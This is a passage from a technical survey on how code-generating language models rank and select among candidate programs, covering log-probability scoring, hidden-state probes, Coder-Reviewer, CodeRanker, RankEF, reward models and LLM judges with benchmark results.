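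MBR avoided the segmented candidate because its text was unlike the others. This protected the answers, but it also excluded the candidate from transcription and translation, where it would have helped. Ugan and colleagues then combined the two methods by having the model compare their choices directly whenever they differed. The combination chose the segmented candidate for only 7.4% of questions and 5.5% of summaries, and it had the best average result of the methods they tried. The gains were consistent only for English and Chinese, so the team left reranking out of their German and Italian entries.

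## Short Python programs: what a code model knows about its own correctness

A program either produces the right outputs or it doesn't, whereas two raters can disagree about a translation. Researchers can therefore count how often a model's first choice works and how often a lower-ranked program on its list works. They have done this for short Python functions since 2021, when OpenAI created Codex by further training GPT models on 159 gigabytes of Python code.

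### Choosing among 100 programs from Codex

Chen and colleagues tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 tasks that they wrote by hand because GitHub already contains solutions to many existing problems. Each task gives the opening line of a function and a docstring, a comment explaining what the function should do. A program counts as correct if it passes all of the task's unit tests, of which there are about eight on average. Similarity to a reference solution would be a poor substitute for these tests, because on four randomly chosen tasks, correct and incorrect programs had heavily overlapping BLEU scores, which measure how closely two texts match.

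The main selection experiment used Codex-S, a 12-billion-parameter version with extra training on correct, self-contained functions. It solved 37.7% of the tasks with one candidate. With 100 candidates per task, choosing the one with the highest mean log-probability solved 44.5%, and the oracle solved 77.5%. The model's own ranking therefore closed 17% of the gap between a single candidate and the oracle [(44.5 − 37.7) / (77.5 − 37.7)].

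The true share is probably higher, because the 37.7% does not seem to come from the same candidates. One caption in the paper lists a temperature of 0.8 for all samples, but the text lists a temperature of 0 (greedy decoding) for Codex-S's single-candidate results. The paper also reports 32.2% for one Codex-S candidate, apparently at 0.8. From that baseline, mean log-probability closed 27% of the gap. This is more consistent with the paper's finding that mean log-probability beat random choice by an average of 11.6 percentage points for pools of up to 100 candidates. The 27% is also approximate, because the oracle's score may come from a temperature of 1.

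A higher sampling temperature makes the candidates more varied, which raises coverage but lowers the quality of a typical candidate. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single candidate and 0.8 for an oracle choosing from 100. A selector therefore has to make up for the lower quality before it can improve on a single low-temperature candidate. Codex-S scored 6.8 points higher when it selected from 100 programs than when it wrote one with greedy decoding.

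The summed log-probability was less useful than the mean. With the original 12-billion-parameter Codex, choosing by the sum could do slightly worse than choosing at random. Chen and colleagues also trained a model to write docstrings from code, and chose the program that made the original docstring most probable. This method did better than choosing at random, but not better than choosing by the mean log-probability.

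### How one index makes a program wrong

In one HumanEval task, the model must write a function that returns the sum of the odd elements in even positions of a list. Python counts positions from zero, so the function should add up the odd numbers at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on. The original Codex solved this task in only 17% of its attempts.

Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, scored two solutions with CodeLlama-7B, a code model from Meta. The wrong one loops over `range(1, len(lst), 2)`, which visits positions 1, 3, 5 and so on. CodeLlama gave this program a higher probability than the correct one. It also failed to rank the correct program first when prompted to state its confidence in each.

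The wrong program fails all three examples in the task's docstring:

| List | Correct result | Result of the wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 8, 7, 1 | 12 | 1 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 30, 13, 24, 321 | 0 | 334 |

Changing the 1 in `range(1, len(lst), 2)` to a 0 would repair the program. Suppose the program has 60 tokens, and the generator gives the 1 a probability of 0.5 and the 0 a probability of 0.4. If the other tokens keep the same probabilities, the repaired program's log-probability score is lower by ln(0.5/0.4), or 0.22, and its mean log-probability per token is lower by 0.004. A different variable name could easily change the score by more. The rest of the loop looks equally natural after either number, so later tokens give little sign of the mistake.

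Starting at 1 is also a plausible reading of the task, because someone who counts positions from one would call the second and fourth elements the even ones. Only the examples rule this out. The correct program also differed in style, since it was a compact one-line expression rather than the same loop with a different starting number, and this may have contributed to CodeLlama's preference.

### A reference solution among three failed attempts

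Ribeiro and Devanbu turned this comparison into a multiple-choice test. For each task, the model scored the benchmark's reference solution and three failed attempts by other language models. They tested CodeLlama, Mistral, Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenCoder, each with seven or eight billion parameters. The tasks came from HumanEval and from BigCodeBench, a harder benchmark whose tasks often require Python libraries.

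On BigCodeBench, choosing the program with the highest mean log-probability found the correct one 4.8% to 6.4% of the time, compared with 27.5% for random choice. On HumanEval, the same method found it 21% to 37% of the time, compared with about 31% for random choice.

A result this far below chance means that the score consistently tracks something other than correctness. The source of the programs may explain part of this. The wrong options came straight from Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4 also helped to write BigCodeBench's reference solutions, but people then reworked and checked them, which may have made them less predictable to a language model. Professional translations were likewise less probable than beam search's output. The choice of tasks probably added to the effect, because the test kept only the 457 tasks that all three models had failed, and the code that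 a language model typically writes for such tasks is wrong.

Ribeiro and Devanbu's second experiment is consistent with the idea that a program's origin affects how a model scores it. Each model wrote ten programs per task at a temperature of 1 and then ranked them, so it compared only its own programs. On BigCodeBench, the top choice by mean log-probability was correct 3.0% of the time for Mistral (against 3.5% for random choice), 5.2% for Qwen (5.7%), 2.7% for CodeLlama (1.6%) and 6.8% for OpenCoder (7.6%). The probabilities were no longer badly misleading, but they were close to useless for picking a correct program.

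### Ranking by hidden states

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token in a text. The next-token probabilities come from the last layer, so the hidden states may hold information about correctness that the probabilities do not show.

To look for it, Ribeiro and Devanbu gave the model pairs of programs for the same task, one correct and one wrong, each with the task description. They recorded the hidden state h at the last token of each text and subtracted one from the other. After centering these differences around their average, they computed the direction v along which the differences varied most, known as the first principal component. They repeated this for every layer, oriented each direction so that correct programs usually scored higher, and kept the layer that worked best on separate validation pairs. The score of a new program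 y is then a dot product:

score(y) = v · h(y)

Finding a direction took about four seconds on average and used only 46 pairs for BigCodeBench and 15 for HumanEval. In the multiple-choice test, selecting by hidden states gave the correct program 50% to 56% of the time on BigCodeBench and 41% to 61% on HumanEval, well above selecting by probability or stated confidence.

The gains were smaller and less consistent when the generators ranked their own programs. The table shows the percentage of 121 HumanEval tasks for which the chosen program was correct. MBPP+ is another benchmark of basic Python tasks. The synthetic direction came from only five tasks that a language model invented.

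| Generator | One sample, temperature 0.2 | Random choice from ten | Mean log-probability | Direction from HumanEval | Direction from MBPP+ | Direction from synthetic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 34.7 | 38.0 | 33.9 | 41.3 | 35.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen | 85.1 | 64.5 | 80.2 | 85.1 | 28.1 | 85.1 |
| CodeLlama | 41.3 | 35.5 | 39.7 | 35.5 | 30.6 | 31.4 |
| OpenCoder | 78.5 | 76.9 | 76.0 | 63.6 | 70.2 | 80.2 |

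For Qwen, the best hidden-state score closed 66% of the gap between random choice and the oracle's 95.9%, and mean log-probability closed 50%. But a single sample at the lower temperature did as well as the best selection from ten. For Mistral, hidden states closed 11% of the gap, and mean log-probability did worse than random choice.

On BigCodeBench, the best hidden-state method's first choice for OpenCoder was correct 8.4% of the time, while a single sample at a temperature of 0.2 was correct 11.4% of the time. The paper reports a 51% average improvement over a single attempt on this benchmark. That figure must also count correct programs ranked below first, because random ordering improves the same measure by 32.5%, although a random first choice is no better than a single attempt. A developer who checks several programs would benefit more. For Mistral on HumanEval, at least one of the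 five highest-ranked programs was correct for 64.5% of tasks, close to the oracle's 67.8%. Few of the differences between ranking methods were statistically significant.

The directions also transferred unreliably to new data. In the multiple-choice test on BigCodeBench, the MBPP+ direction scored between 26% and 48%, below the benchmark's own direction for every model. The synthetic direction scored only 12% with Qwen, well below chance, but 63% with the same model on HumanEval. When the generators ranked their own programs, the synthetic direction was often the best available, while the MBPP+ direction reduced Qwen's HumanEval score to 28.1%.

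The programs' origin may also explain part of this pattern. Each pair from HumanEval, BigCodeBench and MBPP+ contains a reference solution and a model's failed attempt, so the direction could partly distinguish reference solutions from unedited model output. In the synthetic pairs, one model wrote both programs. BigCodeBench's own direction did very well on that benchmark when the correct option was a reference solution, but it did slightly worse than random choice on the programs written by each of the four generators. We would expect this if the direction partly reflected whether a program was a reference solution, although the differences amount to only a few tasks.

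Hidden states can also reflect how hard the task is, which does not help choose among programs for that task. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) recorded the hidden state of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at the last token of the prompt, before it had written any code. From this state alone, a probe (a small classifier trained on hidden states) predicted whether the model's first program would pass. Its AUROC was 0.88 on 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. Prompt length alone gave 0.66, and the probe still reached 0.84 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length. Every candidate for a task has the same prompt, so this probe cannot rank them.

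Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, trained probes on hidden states recorded during generation and reached an AUROC of 0.90 on LiveCodeBench in the best setting. The probes' accuracy often dropped on other kinds of tasks, and Di Cicco's result suggests that their success may partly reflect task difficulty. The probes were more directly useful for finding bugs. In programs already known to be wrong, they ranked a faulty line among the three most likely to be faulty 81% of the time in the best setting.

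### Nearly equal confidence in passing and failing programs

Mean log-probability may be too crude a measure of the generator's uncertainty to reveal its mistakes, and a better measure might reveal them. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) tested 17 measures of uncertainty with CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, OpenCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder. Some used the token probabilities of a single program, others compared up to ten samples, and two had a language model judge the program.

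The benchmarks were HumanEval+ and MBPP+, versions of existing benchmarks with more thorough tests. The best measure varied with the model and benchmark, but its AUROC was always at least 0.60 and below 0.70. Six further measures used only the prompt, so they could reflect the task but not the program. The best of these reached 0.70, for CodeLlama on HumanEval+. All these figures compare programs for different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of even these modest scores.

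The average probability of a program's tokens differs little between passing and failing programs. Each figure below is a mean over all of a model's passing or failing programs.

| Generator | HumanEval+, passing | HumanEval+, failing | BigCodeBench, passing | BigCodeBench, failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 0.962 | 0.956 | 0.943 | 0.956 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
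| OpenCoder | 0.956 | 0.948 | 0.936 | 0.934 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.897 | 0.920 |

On BigCodeBench, CodeLlama and Qwen had higher average confidence in their failing programs than in their passing ones. For each model, none of the 10% of programs with the highest confidence (about 114) passed. For CodeLlama, none of the top 25% passed either, although 6.5% of all its programs did.

An average over the whole program could hide a few improbable tokens, so Rathnasuriya and Yang also looked at the least probable 10% of tokens in each program. This separated passing from failing programs somewhat better on HumanEval+, but it enlarged the reversal on BigCodeBench, where CodeLlama's least probable tokens averaged 0.602 in passing programs and 0.730 in failing ones. The values varied much more among failing programs, which suggests that some failures were extremely predictable, as trivial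 or repetitive programs are.

Confidence was more useful on MBPP+. Keeping only the 10% of CodeLlama's programs with the highest confidence raised the share that passed from 46.0% to 65.8%. For Qwen, keeping the top quarter raised it from 65.9% to 80.0%. The same filter did not help OpenCoder, the most accurate of the four models on that benchmark.

Rathnasuriya and Yang compared two of the models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. OpenCoder's average confidence in its failing programs on MBPP+ rose from 0.869 to 0.922, but its confidence in passing programs rose by a similar amount, and its AUROC did not detectably change (0.52 before, 0.51 after). DeepSeek-Coder also became more confident in its failing programs, but its AUROC rose from 0.44 to 0.57. Before tuning, it had tended to be more confident in programs that failed than in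 programs that passed. Instruction tuning can therefore correct a reversed ranking, though DeepSeek-Coder's ranking was still only slightly better than chance afterward.

Rescaling the confidence values does not solve the problem. Calibration adjusts them so that, for example, about 70% of the programs with a confidence of 0.7 pass. One measure of this is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. For CodeLlama on MBPP+, calibration lowered the Brier score from 0.459 to 0.248. But predicting CodeLlama's overall pass rate of 46% for every program would also score 0.248 (0.46 × 0.54), so the calibrated values gave almost no information about individual programs. A rescaling that preserves the order of the scores also cannot change which candidate comes first.

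*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) found a similar problem in Codex, GPT-3.5 and CodeGen2. Before rescaling, the best confidence measure reduced the Brier score by only about 5% compared with always predicting the overall pass rate. After rescaling, the total probability GPT-3.5 assigned to its program reduced the score by 15% on HumanEval.

Most tasks had at least one passing program for a better selector to find. Rathnasuriya and Yang sampled 50 programs for each of the 378 MBPP+ tasks. With CodeLlama, about 90 tasks had no passing program, so an oracle that always picked a passing program when one existed would have solved about 76%, compared with 46% for a single attempt. With OpenCoder and Qwen, it would have solved almost 88%.

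They also told the models to answer only when more than 95% confident, and otherwise to write "I don't know", but the models still tended to write a program. In one case, the task was to check whether a number is a difference of two squares, but OpenCoder's program checked whether it is a sum of two squares. The number 3 is 4 − 1 but not a sum of two squares, so the program would wrongly reject it.

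### Do larger models rank their programs better?

Ribeiro and Devanbu, like Rathnasuriya and Yang, used only generators with seven or eight billion parameters. Rathnasuriya and Yang leave open whether their findings extend to larger commercial models.

Most evidence on commercial models comes from comparing programs for different problems. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested five models from Google and OpenAI on 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, scoring one greedy program for each problem. The table compares mean log-probability with the functional equivalence rate, which measures how many of the model's other attempts do the same thing as the program.

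| Generator | Problems solved | AUROC of mean log-probability | AUROC of functional equivalence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67% | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Probability was least informative for the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving little indication of which of its programs were wrong. Bouchard and colleagues got better results from the single position where the model was least certain, measured by how evenly it spread probability over the possible next tokens. This score reached 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 0.77 and 0.80 across the five models. One uncertain choice could plausibly reveal more than an average over hundreds of routine tokens, although Rathnasuriya and Yang's test of the least probable tokens was less encouraging.

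Larger models were not reliably better at judging programs when asked directly. *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected wrong programs that were probable enough for a model to produce and good enough to pass a weak check, which for HumanEval was passing at least 10% of the tests. Each problem contributed five correct and five wrong programs, so knowing which problems were hard would not help. CodeLlama-34B and DeepSeek-Coder-33B classified about 60% of the programs correctly, where guessing would get 50%, and they tended to accept wrong ones. GPT-4 got about 80% right and did not share this bias.

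Gu and colleagues then asked the models to predict what a wrong program would output. The weaker models often gave the output of a correct program, as if the mistake were not there. They were no worse at judging their own programs than those of other models, so a preference for their own work does not fully explain the difficulty.

Commercial models' stated confidence can also be badly wrong. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026), Gemini's stated confidence that its programs worked differed from their actual success rate by 0.42 to 0.44 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its confidence that they were secure was off by only 0.16 to 0.17.

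Probability can also favor common programs over fast ones. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) tested this on programs that had to run fast, after removing those that gave wrong results. Choosing the least probable of the remaining programs succeeded 80% of the time, considerably more often than choosing the most probable. The proposed explanation is that simple code is more common in training data than code experts have optimized for speed. A comparison over ten pairs of runs gave a p-value of 0.084, so the evidence is still weak.

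### Checking whether the samples do the same thing

Bouchard and colleagues had more success by comparing what several programs do, without running them. For each problem, they sampled ten more programs at temperature 1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged whether pairs of programs would give the same outputs for all valid inputs, and a simple procedure sorted all 11 programs into groups based on these judgments.

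Suppose that, for the task about odd elements in even positions, eight programs start at position 0, two start at position 1, and one adds up the even elements by mistake. The groups hold 8/11, 2/11 and 1/11 of the programs. Functional entropy measures how widely the programs are spread over the groups:

−(8/11 × ln 8/11 + 2/11 × ln 2/11 + 1/11 × ln 1/11) = 0.76

It is zero if all the programs do the same thing, and reaches its maximum of ln 11, or 2.40, if each does something different. Bouchard and colleagues turn it into a confidence score by dividing it by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1, which gives 0.68 here.

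The functional equivalence rate gives each program its own score, so it can be used to choose which one to return, whereas functional entropy describes only the whole set. A program in the group of eight behaves the same as seven of the ten others and scores 0.7, while one that starts at position 1 behaves the same as only one other and scores 0.1. Returning the program with the highest rate would be MBR selection with a utility of 1 for the same behavior and 0 for different behavior. Bouchard and colleagues scored only the greedy program for each problem, so they did not measure how much of the gap this would close.

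The two scores and a third that counts the groups had AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.87 on LiveCodeBench. Across Python, Java and the database language SQL, one of the three was the best method in 11 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The method needs to compare how the programs behave. Earlier versions group answers with a model trained to decide whether one sentence implies another. That model put almost all the programs in the same group, so the resulting entropy was usually close to chance at predicting correctness.

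However, the advantage depended strongly on the benchmark. On 386 Java tasks translated from MBPP, the source of MBPP+, the same three scores reached only 0.62 to 0.70, almost exactly the range of Rathnasuriya and Yang's best measures. LiveCodeBench mixes easy and hard problems, and even a score based largely on similar wording and structure reached 0.74 to 0.81 there.

The judge was fairly reliable when it labeled two Python programs equivalent, but it put 10% to 18% of the programs in the wrong group by labeling equivalent programs as different. These errors make the model look less certain than it is. Five extra samples worked nearly as well as ten, and using five roughly halves the computation.

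As in translation, agreement also rewards a mistake that most samples share, such as starting at position 1. Bouchard and colleagues recommend running the programs instead whenever there are good tests and a reliable place to run them.

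## Code rerankers that read programs without running them

A system needs test cases, the right libraries and protection against harmful code to run candidate programs safely. Inala, Wang and colleagues (*Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers*, 2022) add that unfinished code in a real project often cannot run at all. A reranker that only reads the candidates avoids these requirements, but it has to judge what each program would do from the text alone.

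Later papers still compare their methods with two from 2022. Coder-Reviewer uses an existing language model's probability of the program given the instruction, and of the instruction given the program. CodeRanker is a small classifier trained on the results of earlier test runs.

### Coder-Reviewer: predicting the instruction from the program

Chen and colleagues had already tried ranking programs by how probable they made the original docstring. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Coder Reviewer Reranking for Code Generation*, combined the two directions. For an instruction x and a program y, their score is

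log p(y | x) + log p(x | y)

The sum of the Coder and Reviewer scores is the logarithm of p(y | x) × p(x | y), where x is the docstring and y is the program. The Coder score is the generator's usual log-probability score. The Reviewer score is the log-probability that the same model assigns to the original docstring when its prompt contains the program without the docstring and a request for one. Computing the Reviewer score needs no extra training, only one more pass through the model for each candidate.

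Suppose the task is to return the decimal part of a number. A candidate that contains only `return` might have a Coder score of −3, and a correct two-line program −6. But a bare `return` doesn't show what the function should do, so the docstring might score −30 given that candidate and −18 given the correct program. The totals are −33 and −24, so the reranker picks the correct program.

Another version divides each term by its number of tokens, giving log p(y | x)/|y| + log p(x | y)/|x|, the sum of the mean log-probabilities of the program and the instruction.

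### The link to mutual information

The combined score is closely related to pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more probable the instruction makes a program:

log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] = log p(y | x) − log p(y)

A bare `return` has a low value because it is fairly probable whatever the instruction. A weight α between 0 and 1 sets how heavily to penalize such generic programs:

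log p(y | x) − α log p(y)

By Bayes' rule, log p(y) equals log p(y | x) + log p(x) − log p(x | y). Substituting this gives

(1 − α) log p(y | x) + α log p(x | y) − α log p(x)

The last term is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the order. With α = 0 the formula ranks by the Coder score alone, and with α = 1 by the Reviewer score alone. With α = 1/2 it gives the same order as Coder-Reviewer.

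The derivation assumes that all these probabilities belong to one consistent distribution, but probabilities from two separate prompts may not. Zhang and colleagues also estimated p(y) by deleting the docstring from the prompt, and subtracted it from the Coder score. With exact probabilities and equal weights, this method would rank programs identically to Coder-Reviewer. On HumanEval it solved 55.3% of the tasks, compared with 56.7% for Coder-Reviewer. Dividing by length breaks the equivalence, and with that change the subtraction method solved 50.7% and Coder-Reviewer 62.5%.

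### Three planted programs

To see which programs each score ranks highly, Zhang and colleagues planted three bad programs among Codex's samples for each problem in a cleaned version of MBPP. One contained only a return statement, one printed the numbers from 1 to 50 on separate lines, and one contained only a comment repeating the instruction. They averaged the reciprocal of each planted program's rank, so a program that always came first would average 1 and one that always came fourth would average 0.25.

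The summed log-probability favored the near-empty program, and the mean log-probability favored the repetitive one. The same biases put candidates A and C first in the opening example. The Reviewer score favored the copied instruction, since a docstring is easy to predict when the same words appear just above it. The combined scores reduced all three biases because a low value on either term lowers the whole score.

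Zhang and colleagues then filtered out the most obvious failures by dropping trivial programs and any that a standard compression tool could shrink more than fourfold. They also stripped out comments and printed messages. Even so, selection by summed log-probability began to worsen after five or ten samples on HumanEval, the cleaned MBPP and a set of plotting tasks. Each additional sample is another chance to draw a bad program with a high score, much as a wider beam finds more translations that end too soon. Selection by mean log-probability was more stable on HumanEval and MBPP but also worsened on the plotting tasks. Selection by the combined scores was less affected as the number of samples grew.

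### What the Reviewer added on HumanEval

The best-known results use 25 candidates per task from Codex002, a newer and probably much larger model than the original Codex. Before ranking, Zhang and colleagues ran each program on one test and removed those that crashed, so these results depend partly on running the programs. The table also gives the results without this step.

| Selection method | Reading only | After removing programs that crashed |
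|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 44.0% | 49.2% |
| Summed log-probability | 38.7% | 45.1% |
| Mean log-probability | 56.5% | 60.2% |
| Reviewer alone | 53.4% | 61.2% |
| Coder-Reviewer, sums | 50.6% | 56.7% |
| Coder-Reviewer, means | 57.8% | 62.5% |

Summed log-probability did worse than random choice in both columns. Without the filters for trivial and repetitive programs, it would have fallen from 45.1% to 38.1%, while the best combination would have lost only one point. Most of the improvement came from dividing the sum by program length to get the mean. Adding the Reviewer to the mean gained another 2.3 points, or 1.3 points when no programs were run. Zhang and colleagues do not report an oracle score, so we can't tell how much of the gap between random choice and a perfect reranker was closed.

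The Reviewer was more useful elsewhere. The better Coder-Reviewer version beat the better log-probability score in 43 of 48 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 17 points. All five exceptions involved CodeGen models. With the largest of these models on the cleaned MBPP, the Reviewer alone picked a correct program 42.0% of the time, compared with 43.5% for random choice. Which Coder-Reviewer version did better also varied, so a user would need some tasks with known answers to choose one. With Codex002 on the cleaned MBPP, the version using sums solved 61.5% of tasks without running any programs, and the version using means solved 59.6%.

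The method also depends on being able to recover the instruction from the code. Sun, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Sifting through the Chaff*, found that it performs poorly on programming contest problems, where a short program may solve a problem with a long, complicated statement.

### CodeRanker: learning from failed runs

Inala and colleagues trained a separate model to predict what would happen if a program ran. Their training tasks came from APPS, a collection of 10,000 contest and interview problems. They sampled 100 programs per task and ran each one on the task's unit tests. When Codex generated the programs, about 70,000 were correct, 180,000 ran but gave a wrong output, and 140,000 stopped with an error or took too long.

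They turned each result into labels at several levels of detail:

| Result of the test run | Two labels | Three labels | Detailed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed every test | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Used a variable `i` that did not exist | Wrong | Execution error | Undefined name |
| Returned the text "vole" instead of 775 | Wrong | Wrong output | Wrong type of output |

Some versions of CodeRanker split execution errors into ten types or wrong outputs into nine, and one also predicted the line that caused the error. All of them used CodeBERT, a network with 125 million parameters that had already learned from code and its documentation. CodeBERT reads the task and the program together and produces a list of numbers h. A final layer with weights W converts h into a probability for each label:

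P(label | x, y) = softmax(W h)

The softmax function makes the values positive and scales them to sum to one. CodeRanker then orders the candidates by the probability of the label "correct". Only training requires tests and a safe place to run code.

The label "wrong" doesn't identify what caused a failure, and the training data had roughly 5 to 40 times as many wrong programs as correct ones. Labeling the type of error gives the classifier more to learn from each failure. The benefit was modest for Codex. On the validation problems, the three-label version chose a correct program 39.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for two labels and 36.5% to 38.6% for the more detailed versions. For GPT-Neo 125M, a weak generator that produced few correct programs for the classifier to learn from, the best detailed versions reached 6.5% and the two-label version 4.2%. Ranking by GPT-Neo's own probability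 gave 1.0%, below the 1.4% for random choice.

The next table shows the results with 100 Codex programs per task. CodeRanker had no training on HumanEval or MBPP.

| Benchmark | Temperature | Random choice | CodeRanker | Oracle | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.8 | 26.3% | 32.3% | 88.4% | 10% |
| HumanEval | 0.2 | 35.2% | 42.7% | 69.5% | 22% |
| MBPP | 0.8 | 36.4% | 41.8% | 84.8% | 11% |
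| MBPP | 0.2 | 47.2% | 46.8% | 70.0% | −2% |
| APPS test set | 0.8 | 3.8% | 4.5% | 24.1% | 3% |

On the APPS test set, the gain amounts to 35 more problems out of 5,000. It is also unclear whether CodeRanker was better than ranking by the generator's own probabilities, which requires no separate ranker, because Inala and colleagues compared the two only for GPT-Neo. Mean log-probability closed 17% to 27% of the gap on HumanEval, but that result is for Codex-S, a different Codex model.

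### Crashes are easier to spot than wrong answers

CodeRanker was much better at avoiding programs that crash than at choosing correct ones. On MBPP at the higher temperature, it raised the share of chosen programs that ran without an error from 74.8% to 93.2%. This closed at least 73% of the gap to an oracle in avoiding errors, a minimum that assumes the oracle could find an error-free program for every task. CodeRanker closed 11% of the gap in correctness. The corresponding figures are at least 42% for avoiding errors and 10% for correctness on HumanEval, and at least 34% and 3% on the APPS test set.

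On MBPP, the entire gain comes from fewer crashes. Among the chosen programs that ran, 49% were correct with random choice and 45% with CodeRanker. This share also fell slightly on APPS, from 6.4% to 6.1%, but rose on HumanEval, from 34% to 37%. These comparisons may understate CodeRanker's ability, because crashes are probably most common on hard tasks, where a program that runs is still likely to be wrong.

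A reader can see an undefined name or a missing bracket in a program's text, but noticing a wrong output requires working out what the program does with a particular input and comparing the result with the task. The program from the previous section that adds up odd elements starting at position 1 runs without an error on any list of integers, so its mistake shows only when someone traces an example. Inala and colleagues note that simulating code execution is hard for language models.

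They attribute the failure on MBPP at low temperature to the small gap between random choice and the oracle, 22.8 points against 48.4 at the higher temperature. A smaller gap leaves less to gain, but it cannot be the full explanation, because the gap also shrank on HumanEval, where CodeRanker helped more. The loss on MBPP was only 0.4 points, or two tasks out of 500, so it could be chance.

Sampling temperature affected accuracy more than the ranker did on both benchmarks. One low-temperature program per problem solved 47.2% of MBPP, while CodeRanker's choice from 100 high-temperature programs solved 41.8%. On HumanEval, the figures were 35.2% and 32.3%.

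### RankEF: learning to write the error message

Sun and colleagues give an example in which the program CodeRanker ranks first crashes because line 11 reads past the end of a list. They argue that a label such as "execution error" leaves out most of what a programmer would learn from the error message. Their reranker, RankEF, learns to write the error message as well as to classify the program.

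For a wrong output, the message states the input, the expected output and the output the program actually gave. For a crash, it names the line, the code on that line and the type of error. RankEF trains a network with 770 million parameters on both tasks at once, with the loss

0.1 × classification loss + 0.9 × message loss

Both tasks share the part of the network that reads the program, so what it learns about the causes of errors can also improve classification. When ranking programs, RankEF uses only the probability that each one is correct.

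To compare CodeRanker fairly with RankEF, Sun and colleagues retrained it on the same underlying network. They tested both on APPS problems for which at least one of 100 programs was correct, so the oracle scores 100%. With programs from CodeGen-2B, random choice solved 10.5% of these problems, CodeRanker 14.0% and RankEF 17.5%. CodeRanker closed 4% of the gap between random choice and the oracle, and RankEF closed 8%. On HumanEval, with programs from CodeLlama-7B, random choice scored 25.0%, CodeRanker 27.4% and RankEF 30.5%.

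Ribeiro and Devanbu found that RankEF improved on a single HumanEval attempt by 17.7% on average, compared with 21.3% for their hidden-state ranking. On BigCodeBench, RankEF did worse than a random ordering. This may be because it was trained on contest problems, whereas BigCodeBench tasks often depend on Python libraries.

### Reward models for code

More recent classifiers are larger and learn from direct comparisons. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, trained a reward model with eight billion parameters on pairs of programs for the same contest problem. One program in each pair had passed every test, and the other had failed at least one. If r(y) is the score of program y, the model's estimate that y₁ is better than y₂ is

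P(y₁ better than y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y₂) − r(y₁)))

A score difference of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training raises this probability for the program that passed. Zhu and colleagues also used programs written for other problems as wrong answers, so that the score would depend on whether a program addresses the task.

CodeScaler gave the correct program the higher score in 87.9% of pairs, and its first choice in a group was correct 79.8% of the time. The test problems came from the same collection as its training pairs, so these figures probably overstate how well it does on new problems. On HumanEval-X, which covers five programming languages, using CodeScaler to choose among eight programs from Qwen3-8B raised the success rate from 30.7% to 34.8% in Python and from 26.8% to 34.8% in Java. In JavaScript the rate rose only from 24.4% to 25.6%.

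Larger versions of CodeScaler selected correct programs more often. Averaged over four benchmarks, best-of-8 selection solved 38.2% of the problems with the 1.7-billion-parameter version, 39.8% with the 4-billion version and 44.2% with the 8-billion version, although another table in the paper gives 42.9% for the largest.

The main attraction of these models is speed. CodeScaler took 0.31 seconds per problem to rank eight programs, compared with 3.20 seconds for a method that wrote and ran its own tests. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) found reward models 8.6 times faster than full test suites. But in *Scoring Verifiers* (2025), the best models for writing tests did better than reward models on most measures.

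General-purpose reward models can add very little on hard problems. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, list results for Skywork-Reward-V2, which learned from human and AI preferences on many kinds of tasks. With eight programs per problem from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 66.2% to 67.1%, where an oracle would have reached 81.1%. With 64 programs it reached 68.0%, against an oracle at 86.3%. It therefore closed about 6% and 9% of the gap. (The shares are approximate because the oracle scores come from a new set of programs.)

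On OJBench, a harder contest benchmark, the reward model chose worse programs from a larger pool. Randomly chosen programs from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 37.1% of problems. The programs the reward model chose solved 37.6% when it picked from eight and 34.9% when it picked from 64.

### Language models as judges

A general language model can also judge a program without special training, and it can reason through the code in writing first. Small models have done poorly without such reasoning. In Ribeiro and Devanbu's multiple-choice test, the four models also scored each program by the probability of answering "True" when asked if it was correct. On HumanEval, this method picked the correct program 7% to 27% of the time, below the 31% for random choice. On BigCodeBench, only Qwen beat random choice, with 41% compared to 27.5%.

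Larger studies in 2025 also found frequent mistakes. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) tested eight language models on 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions, and even the best judge often misjudged whether code was correct. On the 5,352 pairs of *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), every judge was substantially less accurate than on earlier benchmarks. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports that judges' decisions are sensitive to the choice of model, task format and prompt wording.

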